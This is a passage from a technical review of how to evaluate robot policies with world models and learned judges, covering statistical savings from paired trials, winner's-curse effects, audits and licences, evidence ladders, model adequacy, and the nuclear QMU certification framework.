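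Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 for the first policy. In principle, the tuned weight could make 60 trials as informative as about 125. SureSim doesn't tune the weight, and it computes intervals that are valid for any number of trials instead of relying on large-sample approximations. Both choices probably reduce this gain. The guarantee of validity assumes that the real and the additional simulated objects come from the same population. They came from different collections, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the collections are alike.

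Simulation didn't help in one case. The team had placed objects for π0 in four positions, one of them harder than the rest. When they left out the hard position, the correlation between real and simulated scores fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and SureSim's intervals were no narrower than those from real trials alone. The simulated scores apparently reflected the gap between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. Before running thousands of predictions, a developer can check for this by using the paired trials to see whether Y − f varies less than Y.

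SureSim also needs enough data. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on simulated tasks with up to 30 paired trials and 20 further simulations, SureSim did not estimate performance better than a plain average of the real trials. To do so, it needed more of one or the other, such as 3,200 further simulations. This suggests that SureSim's main strength is its guaranteed interval rather than its single best estimate.

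### Why a judge rarely does more than double the trials

With unlimited predictions and the best weight, n paired trials give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and predicted outcomes. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with pass-or-fail outcomes and randomly chosen trials. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds. Under those conditions, the judge can at most halve the number of real trials needed.

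An example shows why even an accurate judge may help little. A policy succeeds in 90% of trials, and three judges are each right in 90% of trials.

| Judge's errors per 100 rollouts | 50 paired trials are worth at most |
|---|---|
| Catches all 10 failures but wrongly fails 10 successes | 90 |
| Catches 5 failures and wrongly fails 5 successes | 62 |
| Passes every rollout | 50 |

Half the alarms from even the best of these judges are false. The worst provides no information, since its output is the same whatever happens. Dorner and colleagues show that no agreement rate below 100% guarantees any saving. For example, a judge that passes 90% of rollouts at random would agree with this policy's real outcomes 82% of the time and predict exactly the right success rate. Without the tuned weight, adding its predictions would make 50 real trials only as informative as about 24.

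Dorner and colleagues studied language models, where a new model may answer questions better than the older model that grades it. On two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chat answers, the greatest possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, the saving rose somewhat and slightly exceeded a factor of two for one other model that was weaker than its judge.

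The theorem applies to predicted outcomes from any source, including rollouts in a world model. Its factor-of-two limit holds unless the judge predicts outcomes correctly more often than the policy succeeds. In the earlier example, the judge was right 80% of the time and the policy succeeded 58% of the time, so the limit didn't apply, though the actual factor was only 1.5. If the developer improves the policy to 95% and the judge is still right 80% of the time, the limit does apply, and 50 paired trials are worth at most 59 unpaired ones. A judge therefore tends to save fewer trials as the policy gets better, unless the judge improves too. If the judge makes half as many errors as the policy has failures, the limit rises to a factor of four.

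The counts from the replay tests of DreamTrue and SkeLAM give a rough idea of what video world models could save:

| World model | Correlation with real outcomes | 50 paired trials are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue | 0.80 | 139 |
| Ctrl-World, same test | 0.67 | 91 |
| SkeLAM | 0.25 | 53 |

These figures are probably too high for a new policy, because they pool several policies and come from replayed actions.

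Even a perfect world model can't predict how a single real trial will turn out, which also limits how many trials it can save. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time from half of its starting conditions and 30% of the time from the others. If a perfect model averaged many rollouts from each condition, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.61 with real outcomes. Combining them with 50 real trials would then give an estimate as precise as 80 real trials alone. The real trials are still needed because nobody knows that the model is perfect. Badithela and colleagues similarly reduced the noise in their predictions by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one.

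Like a scorer's error rates, the average correction can differ between policies. In the DreamTrue test, Li and colleagues fitted a line in which Ctrl-World's predicted success rate equals 0.919 times the real rate plus 0.087. By that line, a correction measured on a policy with a real rate of 10% would make the estimate for a policy with a real rate of 90% about 6 points too low. Each policy therefore needs its own paired trials, so comparing many candidates requires many real trials.

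### Why the top-scored policy disappoints

A developer with many candidates may score them all in the world model and run real trials only on the winner. The winner's score is likely to be too high, because a policy can come first by being good or by being overrated. The table shows this selection effect for a judge whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. Both the errors and the true success rates follow bell curves.

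| Number of candidates | Overrating if all are equally good | If true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points | If true rates have a standard deviation of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 8.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 11.5 points | 3.2 points |

Choosing by score can still be worthwhile. In the middle column, if the average candidate succeeds 60% of the time, the top scorer among 100 has a predicted success rate of about 78% and a real rate of about 69%. That is better than a random choice, but promising a customer 78% would overstate the policy's performance.

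Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study this effect in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where learned models called surrogates replace costly experiments. They prove that the winner among N candidates is overrated by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average if the surrogate's errors average zero and are no more extreme than a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Because √(ln N) grows slowly, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the effect.

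Rare, large errors can do more damage. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other 500 are worth 0. A surrogate scores every candidate correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores 1.1. That candidate now has the highest score and is selected, even though the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in true values that its scores explain, is 0.995.

Choosing a policy by its results in real trials also inflates its score. If a developer tests eight equally good policies 20 times each and picks the one with the most successes, its measured success rate will be about 15 points too high on average when the true rate is 60%. The developer should run fresh trials on the chosen policy and report only those.

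### Auditing the winners

An audit of randomly chosen candidates can easily miss the errors that affect which candidate is selected. Suppose the judge badly overrates 1% of candidates. An audit of 50 random candidates has a 61% chance of finding none of them. But a pool of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and in the worst case the judge ranks any such candidate first. For a pool of this size, a random audit therefore has to show that such errors are about a hundred times rarer than the failure rate the developer will accept for winners.

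Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the winners directly. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate pick a winner, measures that winner's true value, and repeats with new pools. Each round tests the surrogate the way the developer will use it, so the number of rounds needed to bound how often it overrates winners doesn't grow with pool size.

They tested this on three tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate: 1,152 settings for one kind of learning algorithm, 576 settings for another, and 15,625 designs for a neural network. They trained 432 surrogates, using six types of model, several amounts of training data, and either representative data or data from only the worse half of the candidates. Each surrogate then picked a winner from pools of 100 candidates. The audit used 120 rounds and measured how often one new random candidate was clearly better than the surrogate's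 winner. The table shows the rank correlation of this measure and of R² with the value lost by trusting the surrogate.

| Task | Audit, representative data | Audit, worse-half data | R², representative data | R², worse-half data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm's settings | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Second algorithm's settings | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Network designs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

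The audit measures almost the same thing as the loss it predicts, so a high correlation is expected, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The poor performance of R² on network designs is more informative, because people often trust a surrogate based on its R².

A method's general reputation also did not remove the need for an audit. On one task, two surrogates of the same type overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so they would have looked equally good in a random audit. But with pools of 1,000 candidates, the first never chose an overrated winner and the second always did.

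### Why predictions can't count as evidence for themselves

Some developers treat a model's predictions as extra measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that in some cases this is certain to give the wrong answer. In one version of the proof, policy A always fails, policy B always succeeds, and the world model predicts the reverse. The developer adds predicted rollouts to the record as if they were real. As the record grows, the confidence intervals shrink around a success rate of 100% for A and 0% for B. The procedure soon certifies A as the better policy without any real trials.

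The remedy is to use the world model's predictions freely when deciding what to test, but to base every conclusion on real outcomes. A bad world model may waste trials on poor candidates, but it can't invalidate the statistical guarantee. Ma and Zhao prove this for choosing among a fixed set of policies by their results in whole real episodes. They leave open how to certify a single training step that changes a policy.

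Prediction-powered inference is compatible with this rule, even though its estimate uses predictions. It uses real trials to measure the predictions' average error, and its uncertainty can't fall below the limit set by those trials. In the example of A and B, the first paired trial of each policy would reveal the error.

In one of Ma and Zhao's tests, a search relied on a surrogate trained on poor candidates. It reported a value of 0.43 for the candidate it chose, but the true value was 0.34. When the search checked candidates with real evaluations, a good surrogate cut the number of real evaluations needed to reach a target from 204 to 94.

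### Licences that expire

Ma and Zhao turn the audit of winners into what they call a licence. In one version, the auditor measures the winners of 120 pools of 100 candidates and takes the 12th lowest value as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. The guarantee holds however the surrogate works, but only for one trained surrogate, one way of generating candidates and one definition of success. If any of these changes, the licence expires and the auditor must repeat the audit with real evaluations.

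All 12 licences they issued for network designs held, with 3% to 10% of winners below the floor. They then changed the networks' image-recognition task and repeated the audits, and all 24 renewed licences held too. When they instead added weak candidates to the pools, the old licences degraded slowly, and the first exceeded its 20% limit only after the mix of candidates had shifted by about 20%. But a developer seldom knows how far the mix has shifted, so renewing a licence is safer than guessing whether it still holds.

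The audit of winners also did better than a floor set by conformal prediction. Both used 120 evaluations and a 20% target. The conformal floor worked as intended for random candidates, but it failed up to 99% of the time for winners, because selection breaks the assumption that the new case resembles the calibration cases. The audited floor failed for winners at most 15% of the time.

These licences would require far more evaluations for robot policies. One evaluation gave the exact value of a network design, but one rollout gives little information about a policy's success rate. Running 50 rollouts for each of 120 winners would take 6,000 real rollouts, or 240 hours at 25 an hour. By Ma and Zhao's formula for noisy measurements, the floor would also have to drop by about 17 points, and up to 25% of winners could fall below it. Few laboratories have 120 separate pools of trained policies,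 so the method is better suited to automatically generated candidates, such as many settings of one controller or many prompts for a chat assistant.

A developer with eight finished policies can more simply run fresh trials on the winner. These trials show whether the winner is good enough to use, but not whether it is the best of the eight. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying the best candidate requires real evidence about every candidate if they share no known structure.

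### Re-examined claims of new materials

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, shows how much can depend on checking winners. Its software chose promising compounds using predicted stability, its robots tried to make them, and it identified the products from X-ray diffraction patterns. In 2023 its developers reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of operation. (The count varies: Leeman and colleagues give 43, and a later correction deals with 40.)

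*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the A-Lab as an example of the pitfalls in discovering materials. According to Ma and Zhao, independent re-examination found that most of the laboratory's claimed successes were misidentified or already known. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind the A-Lab, had already replied to early criticism. Chemistry World reports that Ceder conceded a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

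Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later addressed the doubts about identification and novelty in *Author Correction*. They report that manual re-analysis of the diffraction patterns confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while four remained inconclusive. They also explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science.

After the correction, the automatic identification looks much better than Ma and Zhao's summary suggests. The original team did the re-analysis, though reviewers checked it after publication. It used the existing patterns, so it tested the scorer's reading of the data and produced no new measurements. The claim of novelty fared worse. A diffraction pattern cannot show that a compound is new to science, because that requires a search of earlier work. An audit therefore has to check the specific claim that the developer makes about the winners.

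### Policies trained against the judge

Selection picks from existing policies, while training inside the world model makes new ones that may exploit its errors. Yu and colleagues measure this with the exploitability gap,

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂),

where π̂ is a policy that an algorithm has optimised against the model, Ĵ is its predicted value and J is its real value. A large positive gap means that the policy does much better in the model than in reality.

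The gap after training is easiest to interpret alongside the gap before training. A judge that overrates every policy by 10 points will show a gap of 10 even if training did not exploit the judge's errors. In Ariq and Ahmad's test with a frozen world model, the gap for the running policy that collapsed rose from about 43 before training to 223 after, so about 180 of it appeared during training.

Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers that use world models to train, evaluate or plan for robots, and found that essentially none reported how far the model's score differed from real performance. Many reported how well the trained policy did in reality, which is useful but doesn't measure the model's error. For laboratories that can't run a full test, Yu and colleagues suggest trying the action sequences that the model scores highest and checking whether they succeed.

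The judge used to train a policy shouldn't also give its final score. Training raises that score whether it finds better behaviour or only behaviour that the judge overrates, so a high score is weak evidence of improvement. A second judge may share the first one's errors, so the developer needs real trials of the finished policy. Paired trials from before training can't replace these, because they measured the judge's error on a policy that behaved differently.

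### The price of a guarantee

The cheapest guarantee comes from a run of trials without a failure. If a policy fails with probability q, it gets through n independent trials with probability (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below q, the developer needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

For q = 5%, this gives 59 trials. The table adds the time needed at 25 rollouts an hour.

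| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 299 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 120 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 120,000 |

The trials in the last row would take one person 60 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The first row is feasible, but even a good policy can fail the test. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the developer can't ignore the failure or start again. Supporting the same claim with at most one failure takes 93 trials. The developer should choose between these plans before the first trial.

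The same arithmetic determines how many true evaluations a developer needs before trusting a judge to choose. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the judge's winner from 100 candidates will be close to the best of them at least 90% of the time. Ma and Zhao's audit compares the winner with a fresh candidate in each round. It needs at least 2,995 rounds, or 5,990 true evaluations, even if the fresh candidate never clearly wins. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can use far fewer evaluations in the worst case. Their licence for a minimum value needed only 120 evaluations because it guarantees much less.

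Predicted rollouts don't reduce the number of trials in the table, because a predicted success isn't a real trial, but they can help the developer find failures faster. If the judge flags 2% of situations as dangerous, the developer can test those first and may find faults within a day. Only a random sample of real trials can bound how common failures are in the other 98%, as with the hazard search in Veo. If the developer retrains the policy, even after two million trials, the count starts again from zero.

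## How safety engineering decides which scores may be relied on

A developer who can run only 50 real trials, when a guarantee would take thousands, may still want to use a judge's scores. Somebody then has to decide what those scores are good enough for. Safety engineers have long made the same decision about classical simulators, and some researchers now want to apply the engineers' methods to world models.

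### Approval for a declared use

Engineers usually divide the work into three steps. In verification, they check that the simulator correctly implements its designers' model. In validation, they compare its output with reality. In accreditation, a responsible organisation accepts the simulator for a declared use. For example, a carmaker might accredit a braking simulator for dry roads at up to 100 kilometres an hour. That approval wouldn't cover icy roads, and it wouldn't depend on whether the simulator reproduces engine noise accurately.

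A judge could likewise be acceptable for ranking versions of one policy on picking up rigid objects, but not for estimating how often any version will succeed. Yu and colleagues propose that developers declare a "decision contract" stating the tasks, kinds of policy, form of the actions, length of the rollouts and the decision that the scores will inform. According to Wang and colleagues, an evaluator's worth also depends on whether it is independent enough of the system it evaluates and whether it covers the conditions that system will face. A judge built from the same video generator as the policy could easily not be independent enough.

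Declaring a use is harder for a learned model. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. An engineer has a much less clear way to check whether a scene is similar enough to millions of training videos than to check whether a road is dry.

### Five levels of evidence

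Oefinger and colleagues' proposed admissibility ladder combines accreditation with the principle, from road-vehicle safety standards, that developers must state a system's limits and treat conditions beyond them as a source of risk. A world model must meet each level's requirements before it can move up to the next.

| Level | Evidence required | What the judge's verdict supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Generation quality | The video is coherent and realistic | Nothing |
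| 1: Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet about real behaviour |
| 2: Envelope-declared | Responses match real measurements within stated conditions and rollout lengths, and the judge detects and refuses other cases | A valid verdict inside the declared envelope |
| 3: Failure-attributable | Real failure data, and a method for separating the world model's faults from the policy's | The same, with traceable failures at and beyond the edge of the envelope |
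| 4: Verdict-transfer-validated | A measured correlation between predicted and real outcomes inside the envelope | A verdict that counts as safety evidence |

In the example of the mug with the cracked handle, a judge at level 2 should return no score for the policy that lifts by the handle, because the logs contain no such lifts.

Level 3 deals with failures that either the policy or the world model could have caused. If a gripper closes beside a cup, the policy probably aimed badly, but if the cup vanishes from a closed gripper, the world model made the error. For driving, Oefinger and colleagues suggest calibrating this distinction against records of real failures, such as times when a self-driving system disengaged during field tests.

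A judge with no trusted oracle can't reach level 4, because there are no real outcomes to correlate with its predictions. It may also struggle to reach level 2, which requires real measurements, and level 3, which requires real failures. These can be easier to get than the outcomes of whole rollouts. For example, an engineer can measure how a car brakes on a test track without knowing how a new driving policy will behave in traffic. Still, Oefinger and colleagues' tests of Vista and Epona got no further than the part of level 2 that concerns rollout length. They write that the limit was "evidentiary rather than computational".

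A developer can reach level 4 by shrinking the envelope until it contains only conditions where real trials are possible. The Gemini Robotics Team made some dangerous scenes testable by rebuilding them with props. But the smaller envelope leaves out the conditions where a developer most needs the judge, and extending the verdict to them requires a further argument that isn't part of the ladder.

The top level also has a weakness. Oefinger and colleagues require a correlation without saying how high it must be, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the scores are calibrated. They give the work of Quevedo and colleagues as an example of suitable evidence, but the judge in that work could rank policies correctly while greatly overrating one of them. Such evidence can justify using a judge to rank policies, but not to decide whether a single policy is safe.

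Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as an initial proposal, derived from first principles and by analogy with classical simulation. They haven't established that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also note that there is no general method for detecting cases outside an envelope, and that data on real failures are scarce and specific to each field. The most useful test of the ladder would be whether judges higher on it make fewer serious mistakes, and nobody has shown that they do.

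### Eight levels centred on decisions

Yu and colleagues also rank evidence, but they built their scheme from a survey of what researchers measure. It has eight levels, numbered 0 to 7.

| What the evidence shows | Oefinger and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The video looks realistic | Level 0 | Level 0 |
| It matches recordings held back from training | No separate level | Level 1 |
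| It fits the instruction | No separate level | Level 2 |
| It looks physically possible | No separate level | Level 3 |
| It changes when the actions change | Level 1 | Level 4, if the change is correct |
| The model refuses cases outside its declared limits | Level 2 | No separate level |
| Someone can tell the model's faults from the policy's | Level 3 | No separate level |
| The model predicts success or reward accurately | No separate level | Level 5 |
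| Scores agree with real results for fixed policies | Level 4 | Level 6 |
| Using the model leads to better decisions in reality | No separate level | Level 7 |

Both schemes treat realistic video as weak evidence, and both require a judge to pass an early test of how it responds to actions. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks in which the best-looking models weren't reliably the most useful. Even so, of the roughly forty papers on decision-making they surveyed, only about a dozen measured how well a model ranks fixed policies.

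The schemes differ on whether a model must pass every level in order. For Oefinger and colleagues, who consider only video generators, a model that can't produce a coherent video can't move to the next level. Yu and colleagues say that their levels mix several kinds of evidence and don't form a strict sequence. A model that predicts abstract features, not images, could do badly at the lowest level and still be useful for planning at the highest.

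They also disagree about what belongs at the top. Yu and colleagues rank better decisions above agreement on fixed policies because an algorithm that optimises against a model may find errors that no fixed policy revealed. Ariq and Ahmad's judge, for example, became much less reliable once they trained policies against it. However, evidence at level 7 can't replace evidence at level 6. A policy may improve after training in a world model whose scores are far too high, and the improvement may be due as much to the training algorithm as to the model. A developer who only wants to compare finished policies therefore still needs evidence at level 6.

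Yu and colleagues prefer to report each level separately, but they also suggest a single score for cases where someone needs one:

S = G₄ · G₅ · G₆ · (0.2·S₄ + 0.2·S₅ + 0.2·S₆ + 0.4·S₇).

Here S₄ to S₇ are the scores at the top four levels, and each G is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so one failure reduces the total to zero. This stops attractive video from making up for a failure to rank policies. In the paper's example for tabletop robots, a model passes level 6 if it puts at least 75% of policy pairs in the right order.

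For laboratories with little time on real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest testing three to five policies of clearly different strength. With so few policies, a judge can easily pass the 75% threshold by luck. One that ranked at random would pass about 17% of the time with three or four policies and 12% of the time with five. Yu and colleagues do recommend confidence intervals, which would expose this problem.

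### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Both schemes assume that enough evidence can justify relying on a model. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that no amount of evidence can establish that a model of a natural system is true. They were concerned with models that influence public decisions, such as whether a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe. They use "verification" to mean proof of truth, which is much more than engineers mean by the word.

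Such proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside can affect the result. Natural systems are open. The paper's example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the person goes out, the statement may still have been sincere, because a death in the family could have changed the plan. If the person stays home, it would be a mistake to conclude that it is raining. People make the same mistake about models when they reason that a correct model would match the data, so a model that matches the data must be correct.

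Other models could match the same data, as the two mug worlds match the same logs. A model's errors can also cancel out, as DreamTrue's false successes and false failures nearly did, and there may be no way to detect this without the true outcomes.

Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the common practice of fitting a model to half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. The match is usually poor, so modellers adjust the model again, which makes the second half part of the fitting data. A developer who keeps adjusting a world model until it agrees with a set of paired trials has made the same mistake, and needs new trials to test it.

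The logical argument applies to every scientific theory, including the physics inside a classical simulator, so it doesn't help in choosing between judges. The paper's evidence about past forecasts is more worrying. The paper cites a review of five studies that compared the predictions of supposedly validated groundwater models with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Five studies are too few to give a failure rate, but anyone who trains a world model on logs would recognize the causes. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, some had failed to foresee changes in it, and some had used records too short to show the range of possible conditions.

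Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can partly confirm a model, and that a serious flaw becomes less likely as more observations, and more varied ones, match it. They think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and showing where more data are needed. That would mean using a world-model judge to choose which real trials to run.

### Adequate for a purpose

Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that modellers should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Asking whether it is true is usually a mistake, because they know from the start that it contains simplifications. In Parker's stronger definition, a model is adequate if people who use it in a specified way and in specified circumstances are very likely to achieve their goal. For instance, a storm surge model is adequate for flood warnings if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it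 in their normal way, are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

A model's adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the quantity being predicted, as well as on the model itself. A world model that ranks policies well with one scorer may rank them badly with another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

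Parker prefers to test a model's adequacy directly, on a sample of its intended uses. Where this is impossible, people have to rely on similar cases. For example, scientists need to test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor before any leak happens. They can test it on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, a good result is only weak support for using the model at the reactor.

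One of Parker's examples closely resembles a judge without an oracle. Haasnoot and colleagues built a computer model to rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the year 2100. They couldn't test the rankings, because at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. Instead, they checked whether the model put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds for serious damage, compared it with more complex models, and asked whether experts found its predicted effects of changes to the dikes plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate. Parker observes that they didn't explain why these checks were enough together. A developer whose judge has passed a set of consistency checks would have the same difficulty.

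Parker suggests that when the evidence is too weak for one purpose, we look for an easier purpose that is still useful. A climate model that can't predict warming precisely may still show what could happen. Similarly, a judge that can't estimate a success rate may still find faults that someone can confirm on the real robot.

Parker's reply deals well with the demand for truth, but it doesn't remove the need for an oracle, because saying that users are "very likely" to achieve their goal is a claim about real outcomes. Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They objected that if a model only has to be adequate for complying with a regulation, the regulation itself may be inadequate, and that somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable. Accreditation makes an organisation state how much error it will accept and take responsibility for that limit, though it doesn't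 guarantee a good decision.

Accrediting a model for a particular use becomes harder when the people who build it aren't the people who use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor test when different people produce and use the data. Wallis is writing about models of data, but a company that releases a general-purpose world model has a similar problem, because it can't know every use in advance. The users would have to accredit the model themselves, often without knowing what was in its training data.

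### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to assess every year whether the weapons would work. In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, Goodwin and Juzaitis set out a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which two of the laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, had developed for this purpose. Congress later asked for an independent review, which the National Research Council published as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009).

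The laboratories combine simulations with records of old nuclear tests and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They define "gates", conditions the weapon must meet at particular points in its operation. One chapter of the National Academies' review *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives the example of a weapon whose first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the lowest energy the designers expect from the first stage minus the energy the second stage needs. The uncertainty U is how much the first figure could be too high plus how much the second could be too low.

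Suppose the designers expect at least 8 units of energy and the second stage needs 5, so M is 3. If the 8 could be 1 unit too high and the 5 could be 0.5 too low, U is 1.5 and the ratio M/U is 2. A ratio above 1 means the weapon passes the gate even if both estimates are off by that much. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because U is itself an estimate.

At the time of the review, the laboratories hadn't agreed whether U should represent one standard deviation or two. In this example, if the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a ratio of 2 means a failure probability of about 1 in 270 if U is one standard deviation and about 1 in 25 million if it is two. The ratio is hard to interpret unless everyone defines U the same way.

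The review also warns against mixing two kinds of uncertainty. In one case, 90% of weapons work, and the rest fail because of differences in manufacture. In the other, all the weapons are alike, and the experts are 90% confident that they all work. Using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first case, but leaves it at 90% in the second. The same ambiguity can arise when world models score a policy. If ten models each predict that a policy will succeed in 90% of attempts, a second attempt will probably succeed if the first fails. If nine predict that it always succeeds and one predicts that it always fails, the average is still 90%, but a second attempt doesn't help.

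The reviewers called QMU sound and valuable but seriously criticized how the laboratories used it. The simulations left out some physical processes and treated others crudely. The laboratories used four adjustable settings, tuned to match old tests, in place of physics that nobody fully understood. They studied the simulations' uncertainty largely by varying the inputs, which can't reveal the effect of an omitted process. The method also relied heavily on the judgement of experienced designers, and the number of such designers could decline.

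The hardest question was how far the old tests could support a new design. The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs they had already tested, but asked them to find ways to measure closeness. Until they did, closeness was also a matter of expert judgement. Developers have the same problem when they decide whether a new policy is close enough to the policies in their logs.

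### What a learned judge has and lacks

| Resource | Weapons laboratories | Developer with a learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Past results for the whole system | Records of nuclear tests | Logs of earlier policies, if someone recorded the outcomes |
| Experiments on parts of the problem | Experiments without a nuclear explosion | Measurements of weight, friction or grip, and tests of single predictions |
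| Known equations | Yes, with gaps | Usually none |
| Margins | Physical quantities with thresholds | Usually only successes and failures |
| New tests of the whole system | None | Paired trials, where they are safe and affordable |
| Changes in what is being assessed | Mostly slow ageing | A new policy after each round of training |

Experiments on parts are less useful for a learned judge than for a classical simulator. If engineers find that the simulator has the wrong value for friction, they can correct it. A video generator has no separate setting for friction, so the measurement can reveal an error without showing how to fix it or which other predictions it affects. A learned judge's approval also needs renewing more often, like the licences that expire when the surrogate or the candidates change.

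A robot developer has a large advantage over the weapons laboratories because it can run the real system. It can use paired trials to estimate the uncertainty, U, and compare it with the margin, M. Suppose a policy must succeed at least 60% of the time and its corrected estimate is 70%, so M is 10 points. With a standard error of 5.7 points, as in the earlier example of 50 paired trials, U is about 11 points at 95% confidence. M/U is then about 0.9, so the policy doesn't pass.

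Developers could learn more from each trial by measuring a physical quantity instead of only counting successes. Suppose a gripper must stay at least 3 centimetres from a person's hand and the judge predicts a distance of 8 centimetres. If paired trials with a dummy hand suggest that the prediction could be up to 2 centimetres too high, the margin M is 5, the uncertainty U is 2 and the ratio M/U is 2.5. The developer would need those trials to tell whether a predicted distance of 8 centimetres was safe, and would still have to argue that a new scene was similar enough to the ones tested.
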